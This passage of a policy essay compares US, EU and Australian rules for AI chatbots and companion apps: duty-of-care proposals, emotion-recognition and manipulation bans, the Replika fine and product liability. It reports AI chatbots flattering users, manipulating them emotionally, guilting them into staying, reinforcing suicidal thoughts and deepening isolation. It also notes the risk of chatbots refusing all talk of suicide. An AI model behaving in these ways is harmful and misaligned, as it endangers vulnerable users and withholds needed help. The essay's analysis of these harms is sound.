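California's definition is slightly broader than New York's because it does not refer to a system's ability to retain a user's history and start unsolicited exchanges, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. New York's definition requires the unsolicited questions to be about emotions, so a chatbot that opens by asking about last week's breakup fits it well. A company might avoid New York's law by having its assistant wait for the user to raise the subject, even if the assistant is just as warm afterwards.

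Illinois is the only one of the three states to restrict emotion recognition itself. These systems often misread people, which is a good reason to keep their guesses out of treatment. But the law also stops therapists, who are trained to notice when the software is wrong, from using it to judge whether a client sounds depressed. Oddly, a companion app may still do this continuously if it doesn't offer therapy.

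### The case for a federal duty

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to create a general duty of care for chatbots used by minors. In *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care*, its senior director of policy, Brandie Nonnecke, argued in November 2026 that the United States regulates toys to protect children, yet leaves chatbots "largely unrestrained". That is less true in California, but a child's protection shouldn't depend on which state they live in, as Emma's case may show.

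Of three bills from 2025, the Kids Online Safety Act comes closest to a general duty. It would require platforms to use reasonable care in designing features, so as to prevent foreseeable harms to minors such as suicidal behaviour and compulsive use. The Senate passed an earlier version 91 to 3 in 2024, but the House didn't vote on it, and a House version in December 2025 left the duty out. The bill's sponsors were mainly concerned with social media, so the bill may not cover a chatbot that doesn't host users' posts.

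The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court over defective designs. This would settle whether a chatbot is a product, a question Judge Conway could answer only in part. The GUARD Act, from Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would instead set fixed rules, banning AI companions for minors and requiring companies to verify every user's age.

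Congress does not appear to have passed any of the three bills, and those still pending when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Nonnecke's proposal and two of the bills focus on minors. A duty limited to minors would not protect someone like Jonathan Gavalas, who was 36.

### What a general duty would add to a list of rules

Several of the failings alleged in Emma's case would not violate SB 243 even if her family proved them. One allegation is that Gemini persuaded a healthy girl that she was seriously ill. A reply can do that without mentioning suicide or self-harm, so no crisis protocol would stop it. A jury applying a duty of care could ask whether a reasonable company would let a search engine diagnose a 13-year-old.

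Another issue is how Google distributed the product. Emma's school had blocked the Gemini app and ChatGPT, but administrators complained that they couldn't turn off AI Mode. Google announced in November that it would disable AI tools for schools by default. It still offers no way to use search without AI, and an executive said the two are "deeply integrated". SB 243 doesn't require an off switch, though one might have prevented everything the family describes.

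The complaint also cites tests by KORA, an independent research group, in which Gemini 3 Flash handled teenagers' mental health problems appropriately only 7% of the time and scored 33% lower on safety than its predecessor. Google released the model in the month Emma's heavy use began. SB 243 doesn't require a company to test a model before release or to act on bad results. Under a duty of care, such results would be important evidence, although the family would need to show that Google had seen similar results before it released the model.

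A general duty could cover cases that a list written in early 2025 would probably have left out, such as an update that flatters people who are giving up their medication or a companion chatbot that threatens suicide when a user tries to leave.

Negligence law already imposes a general duty of this kind in many states, and Emma's family is also suing for negligence. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* includes negligence among the existing claims against AI companies. A federal statute would mainly save families from arguing over whether a duty exists, though they would still have to prove breach and causation. It could also let a regulator act before anyone is hurt.

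### Objections to an open duty

Companies complain that such a duty is vague. An engineer can check that a reminder appears every three hours, but can't know whether a jury will find a warm tone reasonable. Newsom raised a similar objection in 2025 when he vetoed AB 1064, a bill that child advocates preferred to SB 243. It would have barred companion chatbots for children unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of harms including encouraging self-harm and putting validation ahead of accuracy. Since almost any language model is capable of flattery, Newsom had reason to worry that the bill would amount to a ban.

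A duty to take reasonable care is easier to meet, because it allows for some failures. Industry groups also objected that Adam's Law was too prescriptive, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). American toy law deals with this problem by combining detailed safety standards with a general duty to report dangerous defects. A model bill from the privacy group EPIC, already introduced in several states, also combines fixed rules with a liability standard. A chatbot law could go further and let a regulator publish precautions that count as reasonable care until evidence shows they don't work.

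The objection about speech is harder to answer. A company that fears lawsuits may train its chatbot to refuse any conversation about suicide, which would hurt people who need to talk about it. The Kids Online Safety Act includes an exception meant to avoid this, which lets minors search for or request any content. The exception suits a social media feed, where the platform chooses what to show, but it fits chatbots badly because nearly every reply answers a request. Google could say that Emma asked for most of what she received. A better exception would protect conversation about any subject but still hold the company responsible if its chatbot coaches a child to hide self-harm.

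More precise rules would not end the constitutional dispute. California's ban on addictive social media features for under-16s is fairly specific, yet Google, TikTok and Meta each sued the state over it on 4 November.

An open duty could also increase surveillance. SB 243's rules for minors apply only when an operator "knows" a user's age, so companies have some reason not to find out. A duty based on what a company should have known would remove that reason, but companies would probably respond by checking everyone's age and keeping more records of users' moods to defend themselves in court. Congress could limit this surveillance by requiring companies to delete proof-of-age documents after checking them and banning them from using safety data for advertising.

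Whether a general duty would favour large firms depends on which costs matter most. A court applying a standard of reasonable care may expect less monitoring from a small company than from Google, whereas an audit requirement can cost both about the same. Opponents of Adam's Law cited its cost to start-ups. But defending one lawsuit over an uncertain standard can ruin a small company that did nothing wrong, while Google can afford to defend dozens. This risk would be lower if a regulator enforced the duty and had to warn small companies first, though that would do little for a child injured before the warning.

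## European Union limits on emotion recognition and manipulation

The European Union's AI Act regulates systems that infer emotions from people's voice, face or body in any setting, whereas Illinois restricts emotion recognition only in therapy. The Act bans these systems at work and in education, and also bans AI that manipulates people in ways likely to cause significant harm. But its rules on emotion recognition don't cover typed words, which companion chatbots mostly use to infer emotions.

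### The dates now in force

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules apply in stages. An amendment of July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, postponed some of them, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late.

| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on inferring emotions at work and in education, on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerability |
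| 2 August 2026 | Duties to tell people that they face an AI or an emotion recognition system |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems, including the kinds of emotion recognition that the Act permits |

The high-risk rules require a company to manage its system's risks, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. They were due to apply from August 2026 but have been postponed. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, confirms that the postponement doesn't affect the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI.

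The amendment also exempts systems on the market before 2 December 2027 from the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly. The exemption does not cover systems used by public authorities. A supplier could therefore sell a voice analyser in November 2027, and private businesses could use it for years without those rules applying. Suppliers that retrain their models every few months would find the exemption harder to keep, though they could argue about which updates are significant.

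### Why the ban stops at work and school

The first ban covers selling or using AI to infer a person's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* repeat two concerns from the Act's preamble. One is that these systems are unreliable and can discriminate, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. The other is that workers and students have less power than the people who would be watching them.

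Unreliability is as much a problem for customers as for workers, so only the imbalance of power explains why the ban is limited to workplaces and education. That imbalance also exists in other settings. Someone who has confided in a companion app for a year has probably told its provider more than they would tell an employer, but they can delete the app without losing their income or their degree.

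A company that breaks any of the Act's bans faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The fines in China's rules for human-like AI are far smaller. The forum also describes EU enforcement as highly fragmented, so how well the fines deter companies will depend on which national authority takes up a case.

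### Voice counts, but words do not

The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data (measurements of their bodies or behaviour). Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) concludes that the workplace ban covers only these systems. But the ban's wording doesn't mention biometric data, so a court could read it more broadly, and the Commission's guidelines would not bind that court.

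The way a person types counts as biometric data, but the meaning of what they type does not. A companion app is therefore recognising emotion in the legal sense if it infers sadness from long pauses between a user's keystrokes, but not if it infers sadness from the message "I feel empty tonight". The law firm Hogan Lovells reports a similar distinction in the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines on high-risk systems, which treat scanning text for illegal content as outside the rules on biometric categorisation.

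The Act therefore regulates voice more strictly than text, though voice is the weaker signal of emotion. Tests by Jing and Laban and by Debaupte and colleagues suggest that models detect emotion better from explicit words than from tone alone. Concentrating on voice makes sense if the worry is that machines misread people. But a company that wants to exploit people's feelings needs to read them accurately, which is usually easier from what they write.

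Under this definition, a developer of a voice product could also avoid the high-risk rules by transcribing speech first. A pipeline that discards tone arguably analyses only words, while a voice-native model that responds to tone infers emotion from a biometric signal. The developer might not lose much by transcribing, since some voice models rely largely on the transcript anyway.

There is good reason to leave text out, however, because any chatbot that answers "my dog died" with sympathy has inferred sadness from text, and a ban on such inferences at work would outlaw ordinary language models in every office. A better rule might depend on what the system does with the inference. Replying kindly to a sad message is ordinary conversation, but storing an estimate of the user's loneliness and using it to time a subscription offer deserves regulation, whether the estimate came from a voice or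 a diary entry.

### A call centre and a companion app

Suppose an airline's automated telephone assistant listens for anger in customers' voices. The workplace ban does not apply. Inside Global Tech's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices under the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) reports that the Commission's guidelines limit the ban to workers' emotions and give this use as a permitted example. The airline still has to tell callers that it is analysing their emotions, and the supplier has to make sure callers know they are talking to an AI unless this is obvious. A recorded announcement could do both. From December 2027 the assistant will also count as high-risk, unless it was on the market before then and its design has not changed significantly.

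The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) explain how to carry out these duties. Telling callers that an airline is listening for anger doesn't stop the airline from offering smaller refunds to people who sound resigned.

The Act bans the airline from using the same software on its own staff. *Prohibited practices*, a list of examples from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, includes call centres that track employees' emotions. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* points out that telling staff about a prohibited use doesn't make it lawful. According to the law firm Wiggin, the guidelines do allow such tracking solely for training, if the company keeps the results from anyone who could use them to assess or promote the employee. That would be difficult in a small call centre, where the person who trains the staff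 may also write their appraisals.

Every call to a human agent contains both voices, so the software has to separate them and analyse only the customer's. The airline could still rank its agents by how angry their customers sound. This seems to fall outside the ban because the software infers nothing about the agents' own emotions, but the ranking may put them under much the same pressure.

Employers and schools could also break the ban by accident. A business that switches on Google's affective dialog for an internal helpdesk, or a school that switches it on for a voice tutor, is probably inferring its employees' or students' emotions, even if it never receives an emotion label. Both could avoid this by leaving the setting off.

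Almost none of these limits apply to a text-only companion app. Its provider must disclose that the companion is an AI but need not tell users that the system estimates their moods, and reading moods from text doesn't make the app high-risk. In *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026) note that the EU has treated companion chatbots as low-risk, with only basic transparency duties. They consider disclosure easy and worthwhile but inadequate, because people can respond to a chatbot with strong feelings even when they know it is an AI.

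### The ban on harmful manipulation

The ban on manipulation applies to text as well as voice. It covers AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair someone's ability to make an informed decision. The person must make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and it must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. An AI companion that makes a user feel guilty for saying goodbye interferes with the user's decision to leave, but an extra minute of conversation is not significant harm. Under the Act's preamble, harm can accumulate over time, so a companion that did this every night for a year might meet that threshold.

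A regulator would need a long series of conversations to prove that. The July 2026 amendment lets the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, order companies under its supervision to open their systems to inspection and keep relevant data. The Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on companies that refuse.

Intent is likely to cause disputes. A company need not have wanted to distort behaviour if its technique has that effect. But the technique must be "purposefully" manipulative, and a company whose model learned from engagement training to plead with users could argue that nobody chose that behaviour. That argument would be much less convincing if the company had seen the pleading in its own tests and released the model anyway.

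A related ban covers AI that exploits vulnerability due to a person's age, disability or specific social or economic situation, again where significant harm is likely. Loneliness and grief are not on the list. Sycophancy can be deadly without fitting either this ban or the general ban on manipulation. Fraser and his co-authors mention a Belgian father who died by suicide after conversations with a companion on the app Chai that reinforced his suicidal thoughts. If the same thing happened today, a regulator using the vulnerability ban might have to show that his despair amounted to a disability. Under the manipulation ban, if the chatbot had mostly agreed with him, the regulator would have to explain why agreement is a manipulative technique.

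### The fine against Replika's maker

The AI Act's rules on emotion recognition cover only systems that use biometric data, but text companions are still subject to data protection law. That law covers typed words because it applies to any information about an identifiable person. A stored estimate that a user is depressed is also personal data, and probably health data, which a company may process only on narrow grounds such as explicit consent.

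Italy's data protection authority used the General Data Protection Regulation against Luka, the American company behind Replika. In February 2023 it ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and to emotionally fragile people. In April 2025 it fined the company €5 million. It found that at the time of the order, Luka had no proper legal basis for processing the data, had given users an inadequate privacy notice, and had no system for checking ages, although the company said minors could not use the app.

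The authority was first concerned about emotional harm, but it imposed the fine for failures in handling data. A provider could obtain valid consent, write a clear privacy notice and check every user's age, and still build a companion that made people just as dependent. The case still matters because a European regulator restricted a companion app two years before the AI Act's first bans applied, without having to prove that anyone had been hurt.

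### Compensation for psychological harm

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive may entitle injured users to compensation, which fines and bans do not provide. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Whether software is a product is still in dispute in the American cases. Liability under the directive is strict, so an injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness.

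The damage can be death, physical injury or medically recognised harm to psychological health. A teenager diagnosed with depression caused by a defective AI companion could claim, but a user's misery and dependence would not be enough without a diagnosis. This covers less than the harm that worries researchers, but more than many American negligence rules do.

The directive also makes claims easier to prove. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. That would help a family unable to trace a chatbot's reply to a particular design choice.

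Companies will probably argue that the harm came from information rather than from the product. The directive's preamble says that information is not a product and gives the content of e-books as an example. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view under the old directive in 2021. A newspaper reader had been injured after following a health tip that greatly overstated how long to leave grated horseradish on the skin, and the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

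A chatbot provider could compare its model's replies to the horseradish tip. The comparison is weak if the alleged defect is in memory, age checks or a tendency to flatter, all of which the company can test and change. It is stronger if the family complains about a single piece of wrong advice.

A model already on the market when the new rules take effect stays under the old ones unless its maker substantially modifies it, so two users of the same app could have different rights depending on which version they use.

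### Whether serious need creates a duty

Suppose Marek, a healthy 45-year-old man, uses the text-only companion. In January he mostly chats about football. His marriage ends in March, and by June he talks to the companion for hours each night and has stopped seeing his friends. He fits none of the categories in the Act's ban on exploiting vulnerability, and he has no diagnosis that would support a claim for compensation.

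According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Wu on the Duty of Care for Companion AI* (2026), the Oxford legal scholar Hong Wu argues that EU law is badly suited to AI companions for three reasons. The law protects individual rights, but the harm develops within a relationship. It treats vulnerability as fixed, though people become vulnerable as their circumstances change. It also regulates companions as products, though they need continuous oversight.

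Wu proposes a relational duty of care that a user's serious need would trigger. Several companies could share the duty in layers, but the app's operator would bear most of it. The argument draws on a branch of care ethics in which a person can owe care without having agreed to provide it, much as a passer-by may owe help to an injured child. The operator would not owe a user what a doctor owes a patient. Only one of Wu's four legal types of companion AI is a medical device.

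Starting with the operator is sensible because it usually controls the memory, the monitoring and any contact with a human. But the operator may not have the money to pay compensation. People injured by Character.AI may face this problem now that its maker, Character Technologies, has filed for bankruptcy. The operator may also be unable to remove flattery that comes from the underlying model. If the duty were shared in layers, a court could hold the developer responsible for that flattery, though Marek might then face two companies that blamed each other.

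A more serious weakness of the trigger is that the duty may begin too late. Marek's need becomes serious in March at the earliest, yet the British trial found that ordinary adults grow attached to a relationship-seeking chatbot within weeks. By the time the duty begins, he may already confide only in the companion. It is also unclear whether the duty would begin with his need or with the operator's knowledge of it. If it begins with need, an operator could fail in its duty to someone who never mentioned his trouble, but requiring knowledge would give operators a reason not to look for it. The familiar test of what a company should have known is a workable compromise, though someone would still have to decide how closely companies must look.

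Wu's method of bringing the duty into law is more practical. Wu would use the duty to interpret open-ended terms in existing law rather than propose a new statute. The test under the Product Liability Directive, for example, is whether a product is as safe as people are entitled to expect. A court could hold that a man in Marek's position is entitled to expect his companion not to discourage him from seeing his friends. The drawback is that courts in 27 countries would develop the idea one case at a time.

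### A duty based on power

Fraser and colleagues argue that the duty should begin earlier. They compare the California and New York laws with OpenAI's policies and an Australian industry code, and conclude that all of them address particular dangers but leave companies' power over users intact. Providers profit when people rely on them emotionally, but the burden falls on users, families and public services, much as a factory's pollution falls on its neighbours. Many areas of law impose extra obligations on those who benefit from another person's reliance. On this view, the provider owed Marek care in January, when he was only talking about football.

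They rate the Australian code as the most balanced of the four. Industry drafted it, the country's online safety regulator enforces it, and penalties reach A$49.9 million. It requires risk assessments, annual reports and dedicated safety staff, but contains little about unhealthy relationships with chatbots. The three researchers disclose that one of them has an honorary advisory role with that regulator, which is a reason to be a little cautious about their praise, though they also criticise the code.

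The proposed open-ended duty would require providers to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm and to act in users' best interests. The second requirement is closer to a duty of loyalty, and the provider might have to advise Marek to cancel his subscription. The proposal leaves a full theory of the duty to later work, so a legislature adopting it would have to choose between reasonable care and loyalty. Reasonable care is much easier to impose on an ordinary business.

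### Vulnerability that the companion creates

Xu and colleagues offer a different reason for holding the provider responsible. They borrow the term "pathogenic vulnerability" from bioethics, where it means vulnerability that an attempt to help creates or worsens. Marek's companion comforts him every night, which makes his friends seem like hard work and deepens his isolation. The provider has then added to the danger, and courts treat that more strictly than failing to rescue someone.

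The evidence for this mechanism is modest. Ibrahim and colleagues tested an affirming chatbot and found only a small effect on people's satisfaction with their social lives. Nobody has shown how often the process goes as far as it does with Marek, so a court would need evidence from his own conversations.

Xu and colleagues also criticize lists of vulnerable groups. In their example, a 78-year-old who lives alone, has heart failure and is grieving for a spouse could fall under separate rules for older, sick and isolated people, and those rules might conflict. Someone like Marek would match no category. Xu and colleagues would keep group membership as a reason to raise the level of protection, especially for children, but let the user's situation determine the response. They define that situation by the user's condition, the content of the conversation, the direction of the relationship and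 product features such as memory.

Their safeguards conflict, however. They say that growing attachment is visible only across many conversations, but they also want every assessment of a user to expire, so that the system never labels a person permanently. If the system deletes its assessments, it can't detect that Marek has become steadily more isolated since March. It could reassess his old conversations each time, but then it would have to store his most intimate material to avoid storing a label. They also concede that current systems can't reliably do what their framework requires.

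### Paternalism and uncertainty

Marek might say that the companion is the best part of his day and that nobody else should interfere. Xu and colleagues criticise group labels as paternalistic, yet their framework would forbid terms of endearment and would never treat a user's agreement as authorisation. Adults who knowingly want an affectionate companion would lose it because of a risk to others. Fraser and colleagues point out that loneliness is neither necessary nor sufficient for intense use, and that companions often supplement people's relationships without replacing them.

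A duty can avoid much of this by restricting what the company does instead of what the user chooses. The companion could call Marek "darling" but could not tell him that nobody else understands him, because it has no grounds for that claim and the claim turns him against his friends. It could also ask whether he has seen them lately and accept his answer. Xu and colleagues would let users dispute what the system infers about them and have the conversation change accordingly, which helps protect them from mistaken guesses.

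But a user's wishes can't be the only consideration. In the British trial, some people came to want the AI more over the month but like it less, so continued use doesn't prove that a companion is good for someone.

Companies would object that they can't know in advance what an open-ended duty requires. Fraser and colleagues expect this objection and cite the United Kingdom as a warning. It set out to create a broad duty of care for online platforms but ended up with fairly specific rules, and a platform that follows them is protected from liability. Fraser and colleagues want regulators and industry to write guidance together, but they don't think following it should be enough for a company to escape liability.

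Under the AI Act, a company that follows an official technical standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers. This gives engineers something definite to build to, but a court can still find the product defective under the Product Liability Directive if the standard doesn't address a danger. The main obstacle to relying on these standards is that they are late, and those for high-risk systems won't help with text companions outside that category.

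Uncertainty about users is harder to reduce than uncertainty about the law. Nobody knows at what point attachment becomes serious need, and large penalties for missing it would push providers to interrupt everyone's conversations and keep more records of users' moods. A workable duty would therefore begin with precautions that don't depend on diagnosing anyone, such as testing systems for flattery before release and letting people end a conversation when they want to. Providers would owe a user closer attention only when the user's own words gave them a clear reason.
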